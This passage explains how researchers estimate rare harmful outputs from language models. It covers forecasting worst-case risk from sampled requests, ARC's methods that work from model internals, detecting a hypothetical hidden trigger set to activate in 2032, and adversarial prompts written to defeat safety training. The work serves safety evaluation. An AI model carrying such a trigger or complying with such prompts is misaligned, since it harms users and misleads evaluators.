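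For the main test, they generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed chances. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

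The method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because that can be calculated without repeated sampling. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 real responses per request, using a keyword to identify useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. The efficient estimates of Angell and colleagues could make larger tests of this kind practical.

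Angell and colleagues tried something similar with their rewrites. They estimated the risk for 30% of the 7,725 rewrites and used these estimates to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because most of the requests in the 70% were rewordings of requests in the 30%.

Jones and colleagues assume that the sampled and future prompts come from the same distribution, and their largest deployment sets were at most a thousand times the size of the samples. Their forecasts also depend on the fitted line continuing beyond the data. A model that would start giving harmful responses only in 2032 might have very low risks on all current prompts, with no upward trend to show that this would change.

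### Estimating risks from the model's internals

The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's internals, without having to see an example. Its account of this research programme, *Competing with sampling*, gives an illustration in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ prompts to find a case. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

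In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for what comes next after a random string of tokens. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

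Importance sampling did best, followed by a method based on the model's internals, and both beat plain sampling. Importance sampling searched for input tokens that made the target output more likely, sampled them more often, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. The second method split the final internal state from each sample into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so $n$ samples gave $n^2$ artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent.

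Hilton nevertheless thinks methods that use a model's internals are more promising for hidden triggers, because importance sampling still has to find inputs that set off the behaviour. Analysing the network might reveal that three internal signals together would cause harm, even if nobody knew which prompt would produce them.

ARC's latest result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), concerns much simpler networks. These are basic layered networks (MLPs) with random weights and random inputs from a known distribution. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. Adding higher-order statistics makes the estimate more precise.

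For rare events, researchers tested a new method of estimating how often a value inside the network would exceed a high threshold. With the same computing power, plain sampling could use 5,695 inputs. It did worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

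So far these advantages apply only to random networks, whereas real models have learned their weights through training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make particular higher-order patterns much more important, and the method would need to know which ones to track. ARC suspects that it could collect this information during training. Even for a 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained models, ARC would consider matching plain sampling a major breakthrough.

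The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also notes that the theory usually starts from a distribution that someone can write down, whereas a company knows its users' prompts only through examples. ARC and AIcrowd, a competition platform, have organized a public contest for methods that use a network's weights to beat sampling. For now, evaluators of large models have to search for dangerous prompts or responses.

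### Targeted tests and rates in use

In a targeted test, an evaluator looks for harm where they expect it, for instance by rewriting a prompt until the model complies. A few hundred prompts can reveal a failure that a random sample of millions would miss, and developers can then fix it without knowing how common it is. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. They can also miss failures that do occur, by trying the wrong kinds of prompts or getting stuck before finding the worst failures.

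Hilton suggests searching for a distribution of prompts instead of a single prompt. To test for the 2032 trigger, an evaluator could write news articles dated that year and randomize the details she can't know, such as the president's name. If some versions would activate the trigger, a good method for estimating low probabilities could detect the risk without her having to find one of them.

To convert a failure rate on chosen prompts into a failure rate in use, an evaluator needs to estimate how common such prompts are. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 30% of 200 prompts written to defeat its safety training, and these 200 are typical of real prompts of this kind. If one real prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, the rate in use from such prompts is 3 per 100,000. If only one in 10 million is, the rate is 3 per 100 million. The evaluator can estimate how common such prompts are from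 ordinary traffic if they are not too rare.

Past traffic is a poor guide to deliberate misuse because attackers adapt. Someone who finds a prompt that gets a harmful response can send it thousands of times and share it with others, so a prompt absent from last month's sample may be common next month.
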